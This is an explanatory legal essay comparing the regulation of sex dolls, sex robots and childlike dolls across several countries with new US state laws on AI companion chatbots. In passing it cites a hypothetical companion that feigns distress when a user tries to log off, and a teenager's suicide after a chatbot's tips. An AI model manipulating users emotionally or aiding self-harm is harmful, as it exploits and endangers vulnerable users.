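# What the regulation of sex dolls and sex robots teaches about governing AI companions

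## What are sex dolls, sex robots and AI companions, and why compare their rules?

A sex doll is a human-shaped object for sexual use, without software. A sex robot is a similar object with movement, sensors or conversational software. An AI companion is a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) meant to sustain a human-like personal relationship with its user, whether friendly, romantic or sexual.

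Customs officers, police and courts have dealt with dolls for years, and several countries make it a crime merely to possess a sex doll with a childlike body or features. Laws specifically about AI companions are much newer. New York and California passed theirs in 2025, and other American states followed in 2026. People drafting these laws can study the rules on dolls, but a rule that suits a doll may depend on something a chatbot lacks.

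### Three products and where they meet

The best-known sex doll is probably the RealDoll, which the California company Abyss Creations has sold since the 1990s. It is a life-size silicone figure with a jointed skeleton that lets the owner pose it, but it does nothing by itself. In the late 2010s, a related company, Realbotix, developed the sex robot Harmony by putting a robotic head on a RealDoll body. Motors move the eyes, lips and neck, but the rest of the body doesn't move. An app on a phone or tablet supplies the conversation.

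Replika, an AI companion that the company Luka launched in 2017, has no body. The user downloads an app, names a character, chooses its looks and talks to it by text or voice. The character's name, stated age, appearance and manner make up its persona. A California legislative analysis of a 2025 bill cites Replika and Character.ai as examples of platforms sold expressly as companions, unlike general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

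Some products already combine a sex doll with an AI companion. Realbotix offered the Harmony app without the doll's head, so a customer could have the same persona as a companion on a phone or as the voice of a doll. The Chinese manufacturer WMDoll has since sold dolls that talk using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Such a product is both an object and an online service, so it may fall under doll laws for its body and chatbot laws for its voice.

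### Kinds of rule

Three kinds of rules developed around physical goods. A criminal ban can make it an offence to make, import, sell or possess an item. Import controls let customs officers seize goods at the border, whether or not anyone is later convicted. British officers have used an 1876 statute to seize childlike dolls. A product-safety standard sets requirements for materials, construction and testing. One example is ISO 3533, a voluntary international standard for sex toys from 2021.

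The other four kinds apply to both goods and services, though companion laws rely on them far more heavily. An age limit bars minors from a product or from some of its functions. Online, it depends on age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, from checking identity documents to analysing behaviour. A content limit forbids particular material, such as sexually explicit text or images. A design restriction limits how the product behaves, whatever the subject of conversation. For example, a law might ban a companion from feigning distress when the user tries to log off. A disclosure duty requires a company to tell users something, most often that they are talking to a machine.

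Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, sort American bills in much the same way, with separate columns for prohibited content and for systems that mimic human emotion. Some rules are still hard to classify. Washington and Connecticut require operators to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, class this as a design constraint, even though it resembles a disclosure duty. Their reason is that a company cannot comply by posting a notice and must build guardrails that hold even in role-play.

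### Five differences that decide whether a rule carries over

A doll is an object, while a companion consists mostly of language. A customs officer can judge a doll by its height, face and proportions, but a companion's sentences do not exist until the user writes something. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, draw a similar contrast with social robots, which usually seem human because a designer chose to give them bodies, faces or gestures, whereas companions seem human because they talk. Companions can give that impression without any deliberate design, and developers may be unable to control it fully. If this is right, a flat prohibition on dolls is a poor model for companions, because a manufacturer can leave a feature out of a mould, but a chatbot company can often only make an output less likely. Most of the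 state laws allow for this by requiring "reasonable measures" against forbidden output, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

The ability to converse also gives legislators a reason to regulate AI companions that does not apply to silent dolls. The findings in the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an earlier version of the state's companion law, describe "prolonged, personalized, and emotionally adaptive" conversations that may influence what users believe, feel and do.

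The next difference is that a doll is sold once, while a companion is a continuing service. A doll maker's dealings with a customer mostly end at delivery. After that, only the owner is left to regulate, which helps explain the appeal of possession offences. A companion normally works only while a company keeps it running, so state laws put the duties on the operator. Eichen and Leong explain that the operator is whoever offers the chatbot to the public, whichever firm built the underlying model. A rule requiring reminders during long conversations is workable only because an operator is still providing the service. The same is true of New York's penalty, described in Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, under which a violation can lead to the chatbot's shutdown. The exception is a companion that a person makes by downloading a published model, running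 it at home and giving it a persona. It has no operator, so for enforcement purposes it is closer to a doll.

Apart from wear, a doll also doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so one inspection or safety test remains informative for years. But a company can change an AI companion overnight. In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, including from companions that users had known for years, and some weeks later restored it for people who had joined before the change. Such updates can help regulators, because a company can correct a fault in every copy at once, but they also mean that an approval can go out of date. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), California's second companion statute, SB 1119, addresses this by requiring a risk assessment before the release of any new or "substantially modified" chatbot. Much will depend on how "substantially" is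 interpreted, since companies adjust their models often and a small adjustment can noticeably alter a persona's manner.

The products also differ in the data they collect. A doll without software records nothing, while an AI companion has to retain something about its user to resume the relationship the next day. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), gives the legal term for this, "persistent conversational memory", which means using earlier conversations in later ones. The law on plain dolls has no equivalent to a rule about such memory, so legislators have to borrow from privacy law. The records also change how rules can be enforced. Police may have to search a home to find out whether someone owns a forbidden doll. A companion's operator can automatically check conversations for signs that a user is a child or in danger,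 but this means monitoring exchanges that users regard as intimate.

Finally, a full-size doll is heavy and bulky and often crosses a border, where customs officers can stop it. AI companions are downloaded without passing through customs, so legislators have had to look for other points of control. California has chosen the operating system and the app store. Under a separate California statute, they collect a user's age and pass an age bracket to each app's developer, and Eichen and Leong expect age assurance for chatbot apps to consist largely of receiving that signal. The signal may be missing when someone opens the same chatbot in a web browser, in which case the operator needs another method. A talking doll exposes a weakness in both systems, because its body can clear customs as a silent object and acquire its persona later from a server.

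### What counts as a companion in California and Washington

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, define AI companions in nearly the same words. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) prints the two texts side by side. Under both definitions, the system must converse in ordinary language and give "adaptive, human-like responses" to what the user writes or says. California also requires that it be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Washington doesn't mention social needs but does require the ability to sustain such a relationship.

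Gluck thinks the phrase about social needs may widen California's scope. The phrase could also be read as narrowing the definition, because it adds a condition. But the word "including" makes the lasting relationship look like one way of meeting social needs, so a chatbot that met them in a single evening might still qualify in California, though it would not in Washington.

Neither definition mentions sex or romance, and both depend on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker intended. Eichen and Leong conclude that California's wording probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The history of SB 1119, which keeps the same definition, also suggests this. It is popularly called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens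 from 'addictive' social media* that he died after "receiving tips from ChatGPT", a general-purpose chatbot.

SB 243 excludes three groups of product:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
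- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, provided that they neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response.

Washington has the same three exclusions, but the first, for customer-service and business bots, doesn't apply if the bot sustains a relationship and generates output likely to stir the user's emotions. Washington also exempts narrow educational tools that follow a curriculum and offer no open-ended companionship. California's SB 1119 adds exemptions for colleges that provide a chatbot solely for educational use and for employers that provide one to their staff.

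These exclusions don't much help the maker of a talking sex doll, because a doll that remembers its owner and speaks affectionately is the sort of voice device both states still regulate. Oregon's statute is less clear. It exempts stand-alone devices that work as a speaker and voice command interface or as a voice-activated assistant, without any condition about relationships or emotions. A manufacturer whose doll had its software built in could argue for that exemption, but Oregon's definition of a companion platform includes combinations of software and hardware, which counts against the argument.

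### Which states have companion laws

Twelve American states had AI companion laws by September 2026, and no other state is known to have passed one as of early December. The important changes since then have come from states that already had such laws. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September. New York's governor signed a second law on 28 October, which bans twelve categories of unsafe features in chatbots for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

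| State | When the law takes effect |
|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025; second law 1 January 2027 |
| California | 1 January 2026; second law 1 January 2027, with most of its duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii | On signing, in 2026; in force by September |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 1 July 2027 |

The twelve states regulate somewhat different things. In Eichen and Leong's survey, the broadest laws are those of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which cover publicly available conversational AI whose main function is to simulate human conversation. The survey puts Connecticut in a middle group with California and Washington, although Tobey and colleagues read Connecticut's statute as one of the broad ones. The narrowest laws are those of Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island, along with New York's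 first law. They cover only systems that are designed to simulate a sustained relationship and that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. An erotic chatbot that remembers its user but never asks unprompted questions could fall outside that definition, however explicit its replies.

Published counts differ because they include different laws. Gluck and Fryc also list Maine, New Hampshire and Utah because their tracker covers all chatbot laws, including those on mental health chatbots. More states may pass such laws. In September, Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on children's use of AI companions despite a senior Republican's objection that it was invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). By November, the Future of Privacy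 Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states, including a Michigan bill that had passed one chamber.

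## Which countries ban childlike sex dolls, and how are the bans written?

Australia, Germany, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom all restrict childlike sex dolls, as do several American states. *Exploring different national approaches to prohibiting childlike sex dolls* (2023) compares the five countries' laws. Prosecutors in Norway and the United Kingdom use laws written without dolls in mind, while Australia, Germany and Denmark have created offences specifically for dolls.

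Legislators can likewise leave prosecutors to apply existing law on obscenity or child abuse material to AI companions with childlike personas, or they can write a new offence that explicitly covers chatbots. Older laws were available immediately for dolls, but Norway's courts took about two years to settle whether that country's law applied.

| Country | Acts covered | Maximum prison term | Is possession alone a crime? |
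|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Importing; selling or distributing; posting | 7 years for importing, 5 for selling or distributing, 1 for posting | No |
| Norway | Making, supplying, importing, acquiring, possessing | 3 years | Yes |
| Australia (federal law) | Possessing; also advertising, ordering, posting and importing | 15 years for possessing | Yes |
| Germany | Making, advertising and supplying; also importing, acquiring and possessing | 5 years for making or supplying, 3 for acquiring or possessing | Yes |
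| Denmark | Making, selling or otherwise transferring; possessing | 2 years for making or transferring, 1 for possessing | Yes |

The owner of the same doll could face up to fifteen years in prison in Australia and up to one year in Denmark. In England, keeping the doll is not a crime, but knowingly acquiring one that was illegally imported is. Maximum sentences are a poor guide to the penalty in an ordinary case. Two Norwegian courts thought a fine was the right penalty for someone who had acquired a doll and done nothing else illegal.

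### Older laws in England, Norway and Canada

British customs officers seize dolls under an 1876 statute that bans the import of various prints, paintings, books and engravings, and of "any other indecent or obscene articles", the category that covers dolls. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Sex Dolls*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, anyone who knowingly acquires such an import can go to prison for up to seven years under a customs act of 1979. Selling or distributing a childlike doll, or keeping one to sell, can amount to publishing an obscene article under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. Sending one by post is also an offence, but only the sender is guilty, even if the recipient ordered the doll.

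Someone who makes a doll at home for private use appears to commit none of these offences. The legal scholar Bela Bonita Chatterjee noted that the cases so far had dealt only with imports, which left the law on conduct within the country unclear.

Prosecutors must first show that the doll was for sexual use, and they can point to its construction, marketing or the accessories that came with it. They must then decide whether it "unquestionably embodies childlike features", whatever other characteristics it has. They have to predict what a jury would conclude from looking at the doll, since neither side may call an expert on its apparent age. In an import case, prosecutors also can't use the owner's sexual interest in children as evidence that the doll is obscene.

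The guidance is less clear about what "obscene" means. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in import cases to use the definition in the 1959 Act, a tendency to "deprave or corrupt", but later says the word has its ordinary meaning in the 1876 statute. A plainly childlike doll would probably meet both tests, but the inconsistency could matter for a borderline doll.

Prosecutors must also prove that the buyer knew the import was prohibited, which is harder because owning a childlike doll is legal. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore tells prosecutors to start from the position that a buyer may not have known that importing one was a crime. They then look at the website that sold the doll, any warnings on the site, messages between buyer and seller, and any special measures for packing and sending the doll. Ignorance is harder to believe if the doll obviously represents a very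 young child.

Sentences for importing can still be heavy. Chatterjee cites the Dobson case, in which the defendant received two years for importing a doll but only eight months for three counts of making and possessing indecent images of children. In the same case, the Court of Appeal accepted that the law should deter people who sustain the market in abuse images, but remarked that the position might be different for people who only use dolls in private.

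Section 311 of Norway's criminal code already covered acquiring, importing and possessing depictions that sexualise children, so Norway did not need a new possession offence, but it was unclear whether a doll counted as a depiction. *Banning Childlike Sex Dolls/Sex Dolls that Appear as Children* (Hendriks-Lundh, 2023) describes how the courts decided this. In 2017 a district court in Fredrikstad convicted a man who had ordered a doll that customs officers then confiscated. The court had no doubt that section 311 covered the doll, but it was less sure whether someone who never received a doll had "acquired" it. It reasoned that if acquiring required physical access, the word would add nothing to "possess".

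The Supreme Court settled the main question in a different case in September 2019, when it held that a depiction can be three-dimensional, as a sculpture is. It also held that legislators had intended section 311 to apply broadly, even though they had never mentioned dolls. The defendant argued that the section was too unclear to give people fair notice of what was criminal, but the judges disagreed because the ordinary meaning of "depiction" was wide enough to include a doll.

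They judged this doll by its overall impression. Its height and flat chest contributed to that impression but did not decide the matter, and its appearance counted for more than the supplier's description. New Zealand also uses an overall-impression test.

One drawback of relying on section 311 is that Norway's parliament never voted specifically on a doll ban. In April 2017 it asked the government to examine whether the section needed clarifying. After the Fredrikstad conviction, the justice ministry decided that no amendment was necessary. But in 2022 the Criminal Law Council, which was reviewing this part of the code, argued that moral condemnation alone might not justify punishing doll owners if dolls do not increase the risk of abuse and may even prevent some. Excluding dolls from the section would now require an amendment.

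In the Harrisson case, prosecutors in Newfoundland, Canada, used an existing child pornography law against a man who had ordered a doll from Japan in 2013. The judge accepted that such a doll could be child pornography, but acquitted him in 2019 because of doubt about what he had known when he ordered it. As in England, showing that the law covered the doll was easier than proving the buyer's state of mind.

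### Offences written for dolls

Australia also first applied existing law to childlike dolls. *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* (Brown and Shelling, 2019) describes a 2016 case in which a Sydney judge ruled that a childlike doll could be child abuse material under New South Wales law. The owner received two years and three months in prison.

Australia's Parliament legislated specifically on childlike sex dolls in 2019. The bill made it an offence to possess one and added the dolls to the federal definition of child abuse material (Australian Parliament, *Combatting Child Sexual Exploitation Legislation Amendment Bill 2019 Explanatory Memorandum*, 2019). As a result, existing offences of advertising, ordering, posting and importing such material expressly covered dolls too. Extending a definition to a new product can save legislators a lot of drafting, but it also applies penalties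 that earlier legislators chose for something else.

Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Possession of Child-Like Sex Dolls etc* lists two main elements of the possession offence. The object must resemble a person who is, or appears to be, under 18, or part of such a person's body. A reasonable person must also think it likely that the object is meant for simulating sexual intercourse. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that the owner used it.

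South Australia has its own possession offence with the same fifteen-year maximum as the federal one. The Law Handbook's *Possession of child-like sex dolls* gives the age for the state offence as under 17, so a doll resembling a seventeen-year-old could break the federal law but not the state one.

Germany's ban uses a much lower age, defining a child as someone under fourteen. Section 184l of its criminal code, in force since July 2021, covers a physical replica of a child or of a child's body part that is by its nature intended for sexual acts. The ban on possession has since led to a constitutional ruling.

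Denmark's section 235 a, in force since March 2022, sets no age. It applies to a doll that "appears as a child" and was made for a sexual purpose. In its remarks on the bill, the justice ministry suggested looking at the doll's anatomy and proportions, whether it seems to represent someone before puberty, and whether its face is clearly childish. As in Norway, neither height nor a flat chest is decisive. Children's clothes or toys supplied with the doll can also count.

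In Denmark, sound effects that imitate a child, in tone or in words, can also count toward whether a doll is childlike, so a talking doll with an ambiguous body might qualify partly because of its voice. The Danish ministry was probably thinking of recorded sounds, and its remarks on the bill leave open what happens when the voice comes from software and the owner downloads a new persona.

Hendriks-Lundh points to an inconsistency between this ban and the rest of Danish law. Fictional child pornography is generally a crime in Denmark only if it closely resembles a photograph, which excludes drawings and written material. A doll can be illegal however unrealistic it looks, and the ministry gave no reason for the difference. An AI companion that played a child in a sexual conversation would mostly produce text, so applying the doll ban's approach to companions would reverse Danish law's choice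 to exclude written material.

The United States has no federal ban. In 2018 the House of Representatives passed the CREEPER Act, which would have prohibited importing childlike dolls and robots or transporting them between states, but the Senate did not vote on it. Later versions stalled too. Several states have passed their own bans, including Florida and Tennessee in 2019 and Kentucky in 2024.

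The Kentucky *Attorney General's Response to the Defendant's Constitutional Challenge* reproduces the state's definition of a child sex doll. It is an "anatomically correct or anatomically precise doll, mannequin, or robot", whole or partial, that has the features of a minor, or "features that resemble" them, and is "intended for use in sexual acts". Kentucky bans possessing, trafficking in and importing such dolls, and permitting or promoting their use. A Massachusetts bill has a very similar definition, and the wording of both is close to the CREEPER Act's.

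Because Kentucky's law includes the word "robot", adding motors or speech to a doll doesn't take it outside the law. But everything on Kentucky's list, including a robot, has a body, and the German term, a physical replica, also requires one. None of these new definitions would cover an AI companion that exists only as an app, even if its persona were explicitly a child.

### The United Kingdom's 2026 bill

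The UK may soon have a doll-specific offence as well. Munira Wilson, a Liberal Democrat MP, sponsors the *Child-like Sexual Abuse Dolls (Offences) Bill* (2026), a private members' bill. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support, but the government backed this one on 4 September 2026, when it passed its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles.

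The UK Government's *New law to ban depraved child-like sexual abuse dolls* announced a specific offence of making, selling or owning a childlike sex doll, punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill also provides for seizing the dolls. Police had found them while investigating suspected child abusers and monitoring registered sex offenders, but no specific offence covered owning or making one.

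A House of Commons committee considered the bill on 21 October 2026. As of late November, UK Parliament records listed no later proceedings. The bill still had to complete its remaining Commons stages and pass the House of Lords before it could become law.

If the new offence passes, it could also affect import cases. Prosecutors currently allow for a buyer's ignorance because owning a doll is legal, and that reason would no longer apply. The maximum sentence for importing a doll would still be two years longer than for owning one, unless Parliament also changed the customs offence.

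Naomi Miles of the Centre to End All Sexual Exploitation welcomed the government's support and called for equal urgency on "digital equivalents" of the dolls. She didn't define the phrase, which could refer to generated images, characters in virtual reality or childlike chatbots. The government's announcement also mentions new offences concerning AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but whether these cover a chatbot persona may depend on whether it has a picture.

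### A small doll sold as a "petite adult"

Suppose a company sells a sex doll as a "petite adult". It is no taller than a child but has the face and body shape of a grown woman. Everyone agrees it is for sexual use, but whether it counts as childlike may differ between England, Australia and Kentucky.

In England, the doll could be illegal even with adult features, because prosecutors have to consider whether it is childlike despite any other characteristics. But they need unquestionable childlike features, and a jury would probably not find this doll childlike on height alone, since many adults are short. If it had a child's face, giving it an adult body or calling it an adult would not make it legal. The label would matter mainly as evidence of what the buyer knew.

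Australia's ban covers dolls that resemble someone who is, or appears to be, under 18. This is difficult to apply because many seventeen-year-olds look like adults. Banning every doll that could pass for seventeen would cover many ordinary sex dolls, so a court would probably look for clearer signs of youth in the face or proportions. The statute's reference to a reasonable person doesn't help, because it applies to the doll's intended use, not its apparent age. The scope of the ban is therefore uncertain, which is uncomfortable for an offence with a maximum sentence of fifteen years. Germany has less of this problem because its threshold is fourteen, and few people would mistake a doll with adult features for a child that young.

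Kentucky's definition refers to features that resemble those of a minor, but it doesn't specify how many a doll must have or how to weigh them against adult features. Read literally, it might cover the petite doll because of its height. A defendant has challenged the definition as too vague. The Kentucky Attorney General has replied that courts give undefined words their everyday meaning and, where possible, interpret a law in a way that keeps it valid. A court taking that approach would probably ask whether the petite doll as a whole looks like a minor, and conclude that it doesn't.

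That would make Kentucky's approach similar to that of Norway and Denmark, where height contributes to the overall impression but does not decide the case by itself. Their approach seems the most workable of the four for physical dolls because it lets a court disregard a misleading label without making every short doll illegal.

An AI companion can raise a similar problem if its persona is said to be nineteen but talks and behaves like a child. If the companion is only text, a court would have to judge the persona by its manner, which may vary between conversations and may depend as much on the user's instructions as on the company's design.

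### Passing a ban before the evidence exists

Supporters of these bans often claim that using a doll makes someone more likely to abuse a child (the escalation claim). Some opponents claim that a doll can take the place of abuse (the substitution claim). Most of the countries discussed here passed new laws or applied older ones without good evidence for either claim. England's prosecutors must not assume that either claim is true when deciding whether a doll is obscene.

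Australia's government relied cautiously on the escalation claim in 2019. Citing Brown and Shelling, it described escalation as "possible" and compared it with the way viewing abuse material online may lead to physical offending. In *46-year-old Queensland man sentenced for possessing child-like sex dolls*, the Australian Federal Police later said that research from the institute that published Brown and Shelling had found that doll use may lead to escalation "from viewing online child abuse material to contact sexual offending". The government had used that progression, which doesn't involve dolls, only as an analogy.

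Danish politicians changed their minds without new evidence. In 2017 the National Council for Children, a public advisory body, told the government that research had not shown a link between dolls and abuse. It feared that a ban might lead to more abuse. Later that year the Danish People's Party proposed a ban anyway, arguing that not having one looked like support for paedophilia.

Parliament consulted the Sexological Clinic, which found no research that directly answered the question. Based on studies of pornography and violent media, the clinic thought dolls might help prevent abuse by some people but sustain a sexual interest in children in others, including people with previous convictions. Parliament rejected the proposal.

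By 2021 the government was proposing a ban to send "a clear signal" that society would not accept the sexualisation of children. Save the Children Denmark had changed its position and now supported the ban, arguing that dolls should be illegal until someone established beyond doubt whether they led to abuse. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, made a related argument for the 2026 bill, noting the lack of comprehensive evidence that dolls prevent offences.

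These arguments put the burden of proof on opponents of a ban. That is reasonable if a ban can only protect children or make no difference. But if the substitution claim is true even for some owners, a ban could put children at risk, and legislators can't settle the question with "when in doubt, protect the child". They could still ban dolls on moral grounds, as the Danish government partly did, but they would need to defend that reason openly.

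The Danish National Council for Children was the only body consulted that directly opposed the new offence. It asked why the ministry had not obtained the latest research. The ministry replied that it would follow the research but had no plans to commission more. It also rejected a proposal from Save the Children Denmark to let researchers use dolls in supervised studies of treatment, because an exception would make the ban harder to enforce. I think the lack of a research exception is the weakest part of the Danish law, since it made the missing evidence harder to collect.

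The Dutch government did commission research first. Its scientific research centre asked a team that included Hendriks-Lundh whether a ban was necessary and feasible, and the team examined the law in six other jurisdictions. The researchers found no directly identifiable victim and no proof that dolls increase the risk of abuse. One therapist said some clients felt dolls had a protective effect, but the researchers did not consider this account representative. They also observed that legislators had once focused on harm when creating offences but were now acting before the harm was clear, and sometimes mainly for moral reasons.

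The study was inconclusive on whether the Netherlands needed a ban, but the justice ministry drafted one and sent it out for consultation in November 2022. The first empirical study of people who own childlike dolls had appeared only that September, six months after Denmark's ban took effect.

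## How does the law treat dolls and robots that resemble adults?

Sex dolls and sex robots that look like adults are legal to own in most places. *Sex Lex Machina* (Suk Gersen, 2019) discusses several American measures against robots and childlike dolls, none of which prohibited using an adult robot at home. Governments that object to these products have instead tried to stop people from selling them, importing them or renting them by the hour. They usually cite public morality, and judges disagree about whether that is enough to justify the restrictions.

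### Alabama's and Texas's bans on sex toys

The leading American cases concern sex toys, but the laws involved were probably broad enough to cover dolls. Alabama prohibits selling devices designed or marketed as "useful primarily" for stimulating the genitals, and the Texas ban had the same wording. Both states made exceptions, including one for genuine medical purposes. Neither banned owning or using a device, and the Supreme Court had already held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that states can't punish people for keeping obscene material at home.

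The central precedent in both cases was *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law against sex between people of the same sex. The Court held that a majority's moral disapproval did not justify intruding on private sexual conduct. It added that the case did not involve minors, coercion, public conduct or prostitution.

The American Civil Liberties Union challenged Alabama's ban in 1998 on behalf of people who used or sold sex toys. A trial judge twice ruled against the ban, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, twice reversed him. By the third appeal, decided in *Williams v. Morgan* (2007), the only question left was whether public morality could still justify the ban after *Lawrence*.

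The judges upheld Alabama's ban on selling sex toys. Their court had held in 2004 that there is no fundamental right to use sex toys, so the law needed only a rational basis, the easiest constitutional test to pass. They read *Lawrence* as protecting only conduct that is both private and non-commercial. They reasoned that a sale is public and commercial even in someone's living room, and repeated a line from 2004 that there is "nothing 'private' or 'consensual' about the advertising and sale of a dildo". They also noted that the people suing still owned and used their devices. The judges did not defend the policy, but said that courts cannot strike down a law just because it is foolish.

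A year later, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the opposite result on a Texas law in *Reliable Consultants v. Earle* (2008). The law allowed up to two years in jail for selling, advertising, giving or lending a device. Two companies had sued, one with four shops in Texas and the other selling online and by post.

Texas argued that the companies couldn't rely on their customers' rights. The judges disagreed because the Supreme Court had let sellers of contraceptives do so, and had treated a restriction on buying something as a restriction on using it. Texas also defined the right narrowly, as a right to stimulate one's genitals for non-medical purposes, but the judges said *Lawrence* protected a broader right to engage in private intimate conduct without government intrusion. They did not decide whether this right was "fundamental",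 because *Lawrence* had already ruled out moral disapproval as a reason for limiting it.

The judges also rejected the state's other reasons. They saw no rational connection between a total ban on sales and protecting children. They said adults who did not want to see sex toys needed no protection either, since buying one requires a decision to visit a shop. Texas compared the trade to prostitution, but the judges said that, by the same logic, selling contraceptives would be selling sex. They added that a state couldn't ban the sale of a bed by defining it as obscene. However, they limited their decision to this statute and did not rule out morality as a reason for other laws.

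One of the three judges, Rhesa Barksdale, dissented on the sales ban because he agreed with the Eleventh Circuit that selling is public and commercial. The full court declined to rehear the case (*Reliable Consultants, Inc. v. Earle*, Fifth Circuit), but at least six judges objected.

The courts mainly disagreed about whether a ban on selling something also restricts its private use. The Fifth Circuit's view that it does is more realistic, because few people can make their own vibrator, let alone a robot. But one advantage of the Eleventh Circuit's view is that it keeps *Lawrence* from casting doubt on every law about sexual commerce.

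Private use would be harder to separate from commerce with an AI companion, because its operator provides a commercial service during every intimate conversation. A court that followed the Eleventh Circuit could therefore treat even private use as commerce.

*Lawrence* concerned intimacy between people. Suk Gersen thinks the outcome for sex robots may depend on whether a court compares sex with one to masturbation, to a relationship between consenting adults, or to sex with someone who can't consent. In a 2017 survey she cites, 33% of adults said sex with a robot was more like masturbation, 14% called it intercourse and 27% said it was neither.

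### What happened to the bans

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Alabama case in 2007 and has not settled the disagreement since. The Fifth Circuit listed earlier rulings on similar state laws, and those rulings make the two decisions look less evenly balanced.

| State | Year of ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1985 | Struck down for violating privacy |
| Kansas | 1990 | Struck down for violating privacy |
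| Louisiana | 2000 | Struck down for lack of a rational basis |
| Mississippi | 2004 | Upheld |
| Georgia | 2006 | Struck down |
| Alabama | 2007 | Upheld |
| Texas | 2008 | Struck down |

Courts struck down three of these bans before *Lawrence*, so they did not need that decision to find the bans excessive. Virginia also had a ban, but its supreme court had not considered a challenge to it by 2008. Mississippi is in the Fifth Circuit, so a federal challenge to its law would now have a good chance of succeeding.

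The Alabama Supreme Court later upheld the state's ban as well. Police rarely enforce it, according to *Legal resistance to sex robots*, an article co-written by the law professor Gary Marchant.

The Eleventh Circuit came close to reconsidering its position in a case about Sandy Springs, a city in Georgia that had banned the sale of sex toys in 2009. One challenger had multiple sclerosis and used sex toys with her husband. In 2016 three judges upheld the ban because the Alabama decisions bound them, but they encouraged the challengers to ask the full court to overrule those decisions. On 14 March 2017 the full court agreed to hear the case. A week later the city council unanimously repealed the ban.

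The council said it had never enforced the ban, which also conflicted with the city's practice of licensing shops that sold sex toys. The Eleventh Circuit dismissed *Flanigan's Enterprises v. City of Sandy Springs* (2017) because the city had repealed the ban. The vote was seven to five, according to the Washington Examiner's *Southern appeals court dismisses case on sex-toy ban*. The repeal gave customers in Sandy Springs what they wanted, but it also left the Alabama precedent in place.

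### South Korea's dispute over imported dolls

South Korea had no law that specifically banned adult dolls, but customs officers blocked them under a rule against importing goods that harm public morals. In 2017, officers at Incheon seized a 159-centimetre silicone doll. A district court in Seoul sided with customs on the ground that such dolls degrade human dignity. An appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the state should interfere as little as possible in private matters, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2019 (Jung, 2019, *Top court lifts ban on import of life-size sex dolls*).

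Customs officers nevertheless kept stopping dolls. In January 2021 the Seoul Administrative Court overturned a decision by officers at Gimpo airport, finding that the dolls were for personal use and did not corrupt morals. Bahk (2021) reported that the ruling revived a public argument between importers, who wanted dolls treated like other sex toys, and opponents, who said the dolls objectify women. The Asia Business Daily's *Court* reported that judges criticised customs again that July, this time for withholding dolls without properly investigating the facts.

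In November 2021, however, the Supreme Court ruled that customs could stop dolls modelled on the bodies of minors, citing a greater risk of sexual crime (Baek, *Minors' Real Dolls Are Prohibited from Import*).

DW's *South Korea* (2022) reports that the South Korean customs service began admitting full-body adult dolls in December 2022. Since July of that year, it had been admitting only dolls of particular body parts. To identify dolls that represent minors, officers consider overall appearance, height, weight, face and voice. As in Denmark, a talking doll's voice could therefore be a reason to class it as representing a minor.

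The Supreme Court ruled on the subject again in 2026, in a case about three dolls that customs had stopped in March 2020. According to The Financial News' *Supreme Court* (2026), the judges held that officers can't withhold a doll merely because it looks human. Officers can still stop a doll that is explicit enough to seriously undermine human dignity, or one that realistically imitates a person under sixteen. They can also stop other dolls if they find specific grounds for thinking their use will offend public morals, such as use outside private spaces. They must look into why the importer wants the doll and who will use it, where and how.

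This test protects private use, but it is hard for a customs officer to apply. A distributor importing three dolls may not yet know who will buy them, and a buyer can change his mind about where to use one.

### Houston's rule against a robot brothel

Houston, Texas, directly regulated where sex dolls could be used. In 2018 the Toronto company KinkySdollS planned to open a shop there where customers could buy a doll or rent one and take it to a private room. Courthouse News reported that renting a doll would cost $80 for half an hour or $120 for an hour, and buying one would cost $2,000 to $10,000. The more expensive models could hold a conversation.

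Prostitution law probably would not have stopped the business, because it generally applies to sexual services from a person. So on 3 October 2018 the city council amended its rules for sexually oriented businesses. Houston City Council's *Agenda* (2018) describes the ordinance as covering the "on premise use" of devices for sexual stimulation or gratification. The ordinance prohibits sexual contact with an "anthropomorphic device or object" at these businesses. The city attorney confirmed to a councilman that this would end the chance to "try it before you buy".

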